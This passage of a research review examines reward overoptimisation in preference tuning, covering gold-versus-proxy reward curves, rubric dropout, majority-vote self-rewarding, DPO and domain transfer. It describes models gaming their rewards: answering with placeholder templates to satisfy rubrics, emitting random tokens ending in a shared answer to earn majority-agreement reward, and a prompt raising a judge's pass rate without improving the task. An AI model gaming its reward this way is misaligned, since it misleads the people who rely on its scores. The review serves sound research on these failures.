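Tracking a scoring failure as it develops requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage, which would take a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

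They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without any change to the model's weights. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold reward:

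$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-$n$, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$, where the gold reward is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

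With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold reward for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.00 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
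| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With best-of-$n$, ten samples give more than four fifths of the possible gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. The same two constants in the formula for reinforcement learning would put the peak at a divergence of about 403. The two methods have different constants, so this figure does not compare them directly, but it is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same effect. A limit on divergence that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

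Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they checked it at up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they say it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. A more serious limitation is that the gold measure was itself a model. The experiment shows how a small reward model's scores diverge from those of the larger model used to train it. It does not measure any difference between the larger model's scores and what people want.

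The KL penalty is the usual protection against drift, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty, which just made the run settle earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a model from going past the peak gold reward but cannot raise that peak.

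Retraining the reward model can raise it. Suppose the researchers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh gold labels before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, a single stage gives a gold reward of 4.24 and three stages give 6.99. These values are calculated from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not test them by experiment. The calculated gain comes from new information from the gold measure about the answers the model now writes. Most self-training loops collect new answers in each round but no new human judgement, so the calculation does not describe them.

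### What more preference data can buy

Training the proxy on more comparisons also delays the decline. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data led to higher gold rewards, but the researchers could not find a simple law for the improvement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, so the most it can do is to identify the best of those. The largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, which leads to an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

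$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, more comparisons don't help. If the data term is smaller, letting the model drift further doesn't help and risks overoptimisation.

To test the prediction, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy then picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%,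 which clearly rules it out. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and another 500-fold increase would raise it by 22%.

The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The benefit may have come from the wider range of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a language model against the proxies.

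The paper describes $p$ as a measure of how well preference data generalise across prompts, which makes it the relevant term for held-out tasks. With 300,000 comparisons and no limit on drift, the ceiling is about $4.2\sigma$ at $p = 0.01$, $2.0\sigma$ at $p = 0.00001$ and zero at $p = 0$. Preference data can therefore lose most of their relevance to a task before the ceiling falls very far, but comparisons with no bearing on the task cannot help, however many there are. The value of $p$ is unknown for real tasks, so this calculation is useful for thinking about transfer but can't forecast it.

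### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

An imperfect scorer does not always ruin a model in the end. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The same is true of any error that preserves the ranking, and a loop that builds preference pairs from the highest and lowest scores would produce the same pairs as the true scores. Doubling every score also preserves the ranking, but in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving the penalty.

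Random error is also fairly harmless. Suppose that the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. When selection pushes the proxy's score up by one point, Gao and colleagues show, the expected true quality goes up by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If true quality and the reward model's noise have equal variance, true quality rises by half a point for each point of score. It rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Averaging the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, reduces the noise. Four models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a quarter, and true quality would then rise by 0.8 points for each point of score.

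The gold reward fell in the experiments, so well-behaved noise alone cannot explain the results. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to how the proxy scores unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length may learn that longer ones are better, and optimisation then pushes the language model to lengths at which this is no longer true. An ensemble is a weaker defence here, because reward models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistake. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", where reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its faults.

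A score can also rise while quality stays the same. Wahi reports that in one working system, the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after an optimiser revised the prompt. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model's precision at finding defects, the task it was meant to do, did not change.

### Training against a checklist

The 2022 experiments used small reward models and a gold measure from the same family. More recent work finds the same rise and fall when a language model scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the model marks as met.

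In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters in this way. One set of runs used medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, and GPT-4o mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, the current model answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The training judge graded these answers, and so did a stronger, more expensive gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

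Both scores of the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 points to 44. A judge that was too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount could not produce this pattern, because one score fell while the other rose. In a parallel run on science prompts, the gold score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, fell by 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%.

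Late in training, the medical and science answers were mostly headings and placeholder lists. Such a template meets a criterion like "well organised" on every prompt, whatever the answer says. Yang and colleagues propose removing about 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, chosen at random, at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A template is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that addresses the question does well on whichever criteria remain.

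| 8-billion-parameter model | Best gold score, medical | Mean gold score, steps 400–600, medical | Best gold score, science | Mean gold score, steps 400–600, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the best checkpoint would have given a better model than the late average of any dropout run. Finding that checkpoint requires occasional grades from a trusted judge on prompts outside the held-out benchmark, because a benchmark used to choose when to stop training is no longer held out.

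The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues report a late gold score of 23.2 with the full rubric and 26.2 with half the criteria dropped. They ran the half-rubric configuration twice, and the other run scored 23.1, no better than the full rubric. Nearly every other figure comes from a single run. The 7-point improvement on science is harder to attribute to chance. But every late answer from the full-rubric science model reached the maximum length, so part of that model's decline may come from answers being cut off.

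The gold judge graded answers only on the two held-out benchmarks, not on the training prompts. The runs show that the training judge's scores became unreliable on those benchmarks, but not whether they also became unreliable on the training prompts, or whether the model learned something useful there that failed to transfer. The results therefore do not prove that the model got worse at medicine and science in general.

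A refinement called block dropout removes similar criteria together, because a near-copy of a missing criterion would keep rewarding the same template. If three equivalent criteria are each dropped independently half the time, all three are missing in only one step out of eight, compared with half of the steps when they are dropped as a block. Block dropout raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. But the largest gain was again on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where the earlier pair of runs gave the opposite order.

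### Lawyerly answers without a verdict

The reward in *Rubric Dropout* included criteria about substance. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) studied a reward with no such criteria. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded three surface features of the answer, regardless of whether it was correct: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length.

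The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on 320 new questions of the same 16 types fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers, with the share of responses containing a readable verdict dropping from 90.0% to 10.9%. The verdicts it did give were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but this covers only about 35 responses and the difference could easily be chance.

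Truncation is part of the explanation. The model was prompted to put its verdict at the end, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit, and responses grew until the verdict was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of tokens. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would settle this, but they have not yet done so.

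This is a clear scoring failure, because the reward never depended on whether answers were correct and accuracy collapsed on the same types of question as in training. It is limited evidence about real preference training. Nobody would seriously choose this reward, the experiment has one random seed, and a model that began at 50% on yes-or-no questions had no measurable legal skill to lose. A fall of 43 points on a held-out task can come from a missing last line, so an evaluation should report the share of unreadable answers separately from accuracy. The simplest fixes are to ask for the verdict first and to stop rewarding extra length before answers reach the length limit.

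### Rewarding agreement with the majority

For problems with a definite answer, a model can produce its own reward without a judge. It solves each problem many times, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives every solution with that answer a reward of 1. This is closer to a closed loop than any of the preference methods described earlier.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with 32 solutions to each problem. They trained it on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on three held-out sets of competition questions. Early in training, the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy peaked at roughly double the original. With two of the three collections, that peak matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

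On DAPO, the third and largest set, with 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same moment, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun to respond to almost every problem with a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This earns a perfect reward because the reward depends on how well the model's 32 answers to a problem agree.

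Even without such a trick, rewarding agreement with the majority can raise the score without improving accuracy. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time, and on another gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40%. With enough samples, the majority answer is right for the first problem and wrong for the second. If training continues until the model always gives the majority answer, agreement rises from 60% to 100%, but accuracy stays at 50% because the model now always gets the first problem right and the second wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under this reward, the most probable answer's share goes to 100% whether or not it is correct. The early gains in accuracy come from problems like the first, and they end once the model always answers those correctly.

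Other groups have seen the same collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting for three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5 3B after 846 steps on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculates the mass of sucrose as 68.4 grams, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, about a spinning wheel, it writes the correct formula and again answers 0. Both responses received a reward of 1.0. The model could evidently still do much of the work, but training had taught it to discard the result.

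Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to detect when accuracy has peaked. That works, but it brings outside information back into training. The sudden jump in KL divergence could serve as a warning that needs no known answers. However, it coincided with the collapse in their run, so an experimenter could use it to decide to return to an earlier checkpoint, but not to identify the best one.

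### DPO has no reward model, and the same problem

DPO can overoptimise even though it uses no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO and the related IPO and SLiC. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

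As the models moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data, so win rates can start to fall before the model has seen any example twice. The smallest model declined most. Models trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of continually widening it, declined least. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

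The reward model's score can rise while held-out tasks do not improve because the DPO loss lets probability move from both answers in a pair to others that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example in which the data contain one vote for answer 1 over answer 2 and one vote for the reverse, and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Any model that also gives them equal probability minimises the loss, whether it assigns 50% to each or assigns 5% to each and 90% to answer 3, which does not appear in the data. In a small simulated task, all three losses shifted substantial probability onto such answers.

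New samples from the current model reduce this problem, because an answer that has become too probable is likely to appear in the next round and be compared with other answers. This gives the loops an advantage over training once on a fixed dataset, but only if the judge rates the answer as bad.

In DICE, that judge is DPO's own implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of data that differed from the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. That loss is modest for a single round of labelling, but a loop that trains on its own labels repeats the errors, and each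 round's answers lie further from the original preference data.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

If scoring failures come from the reward model's mistakes, a reward model that makes fewer mistakes should produce a better model. Researchers usually measure these mistakes by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold rewards. The link is much weaker with DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a model's win rate and the accuracy of its implicit reward. They found a slight relation with IPO, but only because larger models were better at both.

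In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests reward models on human preferences and on answers that a program can verify. They then trained language models with different reward models and had people vote on the results, to see which benchmark measurements predicted the votes. Accuracy on human preferences was a useful predictor. However, the votes were also human preferences between chat answers, so the study supports accuracy as a guide to chat quality but does not measure transfer to other tasks.

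*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark tracked results well when the reward model only had to pick the best of several finished answers, but was a less reliable guide to results from PPO training. PPO results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model were built on the same base model, and a high-scoring reward model from another family could give poor results.

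*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such cases. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores vary among the language model's own answers (reward variance). If those answers all receive nearly the same score, training has almost no signal, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

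Suppose a model writes three answers equally often, and their true quality is 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks them correctly. Another scores them 0, 1.0 and 0.9, which swaps the best two. The table shows what the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Probabilities after training | Average quality |
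|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 3 of 3 | 30%, 33%, 37% | 2.07 |
| Large differences | 2 of 3 | 0%, 73%, 27% | 2.27 |

In this example, the less accurate reward model trains the better policy, although lowering $\beta$ could correct this, and with unlimited optimisation the accurate one would do better. Razin and colleagues' result concerns the speed of training. Low reward variance flattens the objective, which can make progress extremely slow. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory. Because the variance depends on the answers being scored, the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another.

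The argument applies less directly to loops that build preference pairs. DPO does not use the size of the difference between two scores, so the first reward model in the table would produce three correct pairs, and the second would produce two correct pairs and one wrong one. A judge harms those loops when it gives most answers the same grade, as the self-rewarding model did without its grading examples.

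## How well does preference tuning carry over to a new domain?

Several groups have tested for transfer failures by training models on preferences from one domain and scoring them in another. Most of these experiments use human preferences or a larger model's answers. A study of transfer between languages comes closest to using self-generated data, since the model writes both answers in every preference pair.

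### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: one with only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one further trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, and the fine-tuned model with best-of-16 sampling. GPT-4 judged each version's answers against reference answers.

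All the training data for summarisation came from Reddit. Best-of-16 did better than reinforcement learning, which did better than fine-tuning alone, on both Reddit posts and news articles. But all three scored lower on news, by similar amounts. The reward model agreed with people on 71.6% of pairs of news summaries, against 75.8% for Reddit, so it was not the main cause of this drop. For best-of-16, the drop came mostly from the fine-tuned model that wrote the candidates.

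The instruction-following tests used models that another group had already trained. From easiest to hardest, the tests were new instructions of the same kind as those in training, AlpacaEval, and requests with several steps that build on each other. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuned models on all three. Compared with the easiest test, both sets of scores fell by the same amount on AlpacaEval, but the reinforcement learning scores fell much less on the multi-step requests.

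Kirk and colleagues state in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly when the test is further from the training data. This is true of the absolute scores, but the RLHF model was already ahead in the training domain, and its extra advantage on distant tests comes from one set of requests. They themselves call the results mixed once they allow for that head start.

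Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied. When it summarised the same post 16 times, the summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. Even summaries of different posts became slightly more alike. This did not happen with best-of-16, so selecting answers with a reward model does not cause it by itself. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should in principle have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, lowered both performance and diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions later work that replaced the KL divergence with other measures, which restored some diversity but reduced alignment with preferences.

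### Six training methods and three changes of domain

Karouzos and colleagues ran a wider comparison on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They started from the pretrained versions, without instruction training, and tested the three domain changes described earlier: Reddit to news, engineering to cooking, and cybercrime to violence.

The study compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, PPO, GRPO, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and uses no reference model.

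The runs also differed in how much they used data from the target domain:

| Setting | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | human preferences from the source domain |
| Source only | source domain | human preferences from the source domain |
| Mixed | both domains | human preferences from the source domain |
| Target first | target domain | human preferences from the source domain |
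| Pseudo-labelled | a teacher's answers to target prompts | the same answers, preferred to the dataset's originals |

Pseudo-labels are labels that a model supplies for unlabelled data. Here, the teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote three answers to each target prompt, and each automatically counted as better than the dataset's original answer.

For summaries and questions, GPT-5 nano judged whether a model's output was better than a human reference. To check this judge, three volunteers per domain compared 60 pairs of answers in each of the two question domains, engineering and cooking. Excluding ties, each volunteer agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of pairs. On average, the volunteers agreed with each other on 69% of engineering pairs and 77% of cooking pairs. The judge therefore agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other.

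That is a fairly low standard, because Cohen's kappa between volunteers was only 0.25 and 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody repeated the check on news summaries, where the largest gains occurred.

### What Reddit preferences did for news summaries

The generalisation gap partly reflects differences that existed before training, so the next table shows how much preference training on Reddit data changed the win rate of the model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

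| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before preference training | 59.6 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 39.0 |
| DPO | +25.6 | +2.2 | −2.0 | +1.1 |
| KTO | +21.5 | +15.0 | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| ORPO | +1.4 | −0.8 | +24.2 | +15.0 |
| PPO | −15.3 | +23.6 | +5.1 | +2.7 |
| GRPO | +3.0 | +22.7 | +8.0 | +3.8 |

Scores on news rose in nine of the ten cases, so training on preferences between Reddit summaries rarely did harm there. But the methods rank very differently on the two models. ORPO transferred worst on Llama and best on OLMo, while the large gains from PPO and GRPO on Llama mostly disappeared on OLMo. The table gives one score per configuration and no error bars, so it cannot show that one method generally transfers better than another.

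PPO on Llama also ended with a higher target score (59.7%) than source score (44.3%). By this measure, the model improved on news, but part of the difference comes from it getting worse at Reddit summaries, the task it was training on.

The choice of starting model affected the result as much as the choice of method. When Karouzos and colleagues applied DPO directly to the pretrained Llama, its win rate rose by 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. They cite the 31.8-point gap between the two domains after training as a sign of poor generalisation, but the gap was already 29.0 points before training. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to write a proper summary, which a pretrained model does unreliably. The same training on OLMo changed neither win rate by more than 3 points.

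The mixed setting gives the best evidence that preferences themselves can transfer. Both models were fine-tuned on human summaries from both domains, so they had seen examples of good news summaries, but the preferences used for DPO covered only Reddit. DPO still raised Llama's news score from 57.3% to 68.5% and OLMo's from 40.4% to 66.9%. These gains were 43% and 57% as large as the gains on Reddit.

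The order of training also affected the news score. Fine-tuning Llama on news and then Reddit gave 56.4%, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Adding a round of Reddit fine-tuning between news fine-tuning and DPO raised the final news score from 56.8% to 65.6%.

On cooking questions, the generalisation gaps were close to zero, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the change of domain leaves helpfulness largely unaffected. The changes in score suggest that preference tuning can carry over less well than this. OLMo scored 64.4% on cooking after fine-tuning on engineering answers, and adding engineering preferences lowered that score by 5.8 to 16.3 points across all five methods. Llama's score changed by no more than about 2 points with any method.

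A win rate can hide a mismatch between a model's style and the new domain. For example, a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The pretrained Llama answered that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After DPO on engineering preferences, it explained at length how they stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge often rated this engineering style as helpful, even where it did not suit a cooking question.

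### Learning the new domain from a larger model

The teacher's answers mattered much more than the choice of method. The next table compares news win rates after training on Reddit data alone and after training on the teacher's news summaries.

| Method | Llama, Reddit data | Llama, teacher's data | OLMo, Reddit data | OLMo, teacher's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1 | 83.4 | 39.0 | 70.5 |
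| DPO | 38.3 | 78.5 | 40.1 | 72.3 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 83.0 | 39.6 | 70.2 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 82.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 |
| PPO | 59.7 | 61.4 | 41.7 | 60.9 |
| GRPO | 58.8 | 80.2 | 42.8 | 68.9 |

Switching to the teacher's data raised the news score by an average of 32 points for Llama and 26 for OLMo. With that data, all the methods except PPO scored within 5 points of each other on each model. For most of these runs, the synthetic data mattered more than the choice of loss.

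Llama's best result, 83.4%, came from supervised fine-tuning alone, and every preference method applied after it lowered the score. On OLMo, DPO added 1.7 points and ORPO added 0.9, while the other methods lowered the score. Almost all of the gain therefore came from distillation. The experiments with GPT-4o as a teacher lacked a control like this fine-tuning run, although they used a different task and different models.

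The training data also closely matched the test. The preference pairs trained the model to favour the teacher's summary over the human one, and the judge then compared the model's summary with a human one. On a sample of 200 training pairs, the same judge preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time. A model that imitated the teacher would therefore be likely to have a high win rate, even if it had not learned what news readers want.

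With a tenth of the teacher's data, Llama scored 83.7% after fine-tuning and 84.4% after KTO, slightly more than with the full set. This fits the idea that the model was learning a style of summary, which takes far fewer examples than learning a new skill.

However, the style the model copied from its teacher also transferred very well from news to Reddit, at least by this judge's scores. The pseudo-labelled runs used no Reddit data, so Reddit was the unfamiliar domain for them. Fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries raised Llama's Reddit score from 45.0% to 95.7%, higher than any run trained on Reddit preferences.

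In the safety experiment, the teacher had instructions to decline harmful requests firmly and suggest legal alternatives. The score was the share of answers that an OpenAI moderation program did not flag as unsafe. On requests about violence, Llama scored 32.9% and OLMo 48.2% before training, and both scored above 95% after KTO with the teacher's answers. The score does not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would also do well.

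In these pseudo-labelled runs, the prompts came from the target domain, and a model about nine times as large wrote the preferred answers. The runs show that a small model can adapt to a known domain without new human labels if a capable teacher is available. They don't show that a model can teach itself to handle an unseen domain. To test that, an experimenter would have to replace the teacher's answers with the student's own and keep the target prompts out of training.

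### Higher scores, less variety

The models trained on the teacher's answers also gave nearly the same answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues measured this on Llama's news summaries with the diversity scores described earlier, where higher numbers mean more variety.

| Training data | Method | News win rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | fine-tuning | 36.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
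| Reddit | DPO | 38.3 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Reddit | GRPO | 58.8 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | DPO | 68.5 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Teacher's answers | fine-tuning | 83.4 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Teacher's answers | DPO | 78.5 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Teacher's answers | GRPO | 80.2 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.07 for variety of meaning means that two summaries of the same article have an average similarity of 0.93. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers produced this collapse in variety without any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the students overfitted to the teacher's predictable templates.

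High scores do not always require so little variety, since GRPO with the teacher's data scored 3 points below fine-tuning but kept far more variety. The paper concludes that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity better than methods like DPO, but its figures only partly support this. With Reddit data alone, PPO, also an online method, had the least variety of meaning of the six methods, at 0.21.

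The loss matters more for some uses than for others. It may even help with summaries, because the models trained on the teacher's answers also contradicted themselves less often. It would hurt a writer who wants several ideas for a story. It would also make self-training harder, because forming useful pairs requires answers of different quality to the same prompt.

### From English preferences to other languages

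*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested whether preferences learned in English can guide training in other languages, using EuroLLM 9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. A translation program turned 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages, and each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language. An outside reward model, trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual base model, scored the answers.

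They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one, because earlier work in English had found that this worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. They then ran one epoch of DPO, either on each language separately or on all of them together.

The benefits on standard tasks were small. After training on all the languages together, EuroLLM gained 0.4 points and Aya 0.1, averaged over the seven languages. Changes in the average score for each language ranged from −1.3 to +1.2 points for EuroLLM and from −0.5 to +0.6 for Aya.

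EuroLLM also improved in three languages that were not in the training data, gaining 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Scores rose on 7 of 11 datasets. These gains are encouraging but could easily be chance. The three languages are also close relatives of Danish and Spanish, which were in the training data, and EuroLLM's pretraining data probably included all three.

Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers did much worse, lowering scores by 5 to 8 points in the same three languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's use of contrasting answers. But fine-tuning ran at a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, which could by itself explain much of the forgetting. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each method.

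The results on open-ended requests were better. With a Qwen model as the judge, each trained model beat its starting version in all seven languages, with length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM and 56% to 66% for Aya. With a judge from another company, Mistral, EuroLLM's win rates were lower, at 51% to 57%, and Aya's were below 50% in Danish and English.

The disagreement has two plausible explanations. The reward model, like the Qwen judge, was built on a Qwen model, so the two may have favoured the same kinds of answers, which would be a form of the preference leakage described earlier. The Mistral judge was less accurate on a multilingual test of judging, at 79% against the Qwen judge's 91%, and may have missed real improvements.

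Each model learned only from its own text, so the experiment depends less on outside answers than pseudo-labelling does. In the *CroCo* paper's ablations, the benefits were smaller when the answers came from another model. The labels still came from an outside reward model, which may favour English conventions in other languages. *CAPO* (2025) warns of a similar problem with preference data translated from English, which often carry over biases and artefacts from the source language.

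### Do other studies agree?

Results from other studies differ on which method generalises best. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) trained vision-language models on one answer format and tested them on another. Given the same amount of data, DPO learned more slowly than supervised fine-tuning but did better on the new format, and combining the two losses did best. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on one task about their own behaviour and tested them on others. Three recipes that used supervised fine-tuning ended below the untrained model, while three that used only reinforcement learning ended above it.

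Other results point the opposite way. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapted a Llama model to statistics, GRPO often harmed general abilities while bringing modest gains in statistics, whereas DPO preserved or improved general abilities. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning could match or exceed reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks if the training instructions varied enough. According to its analysis, fine-tuned models had seemed to memorise mainly because every training example used the same prompt. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, proving under simplified assumptions that fine-tuning generalises to new problems when the training data cover the methods those problems require.

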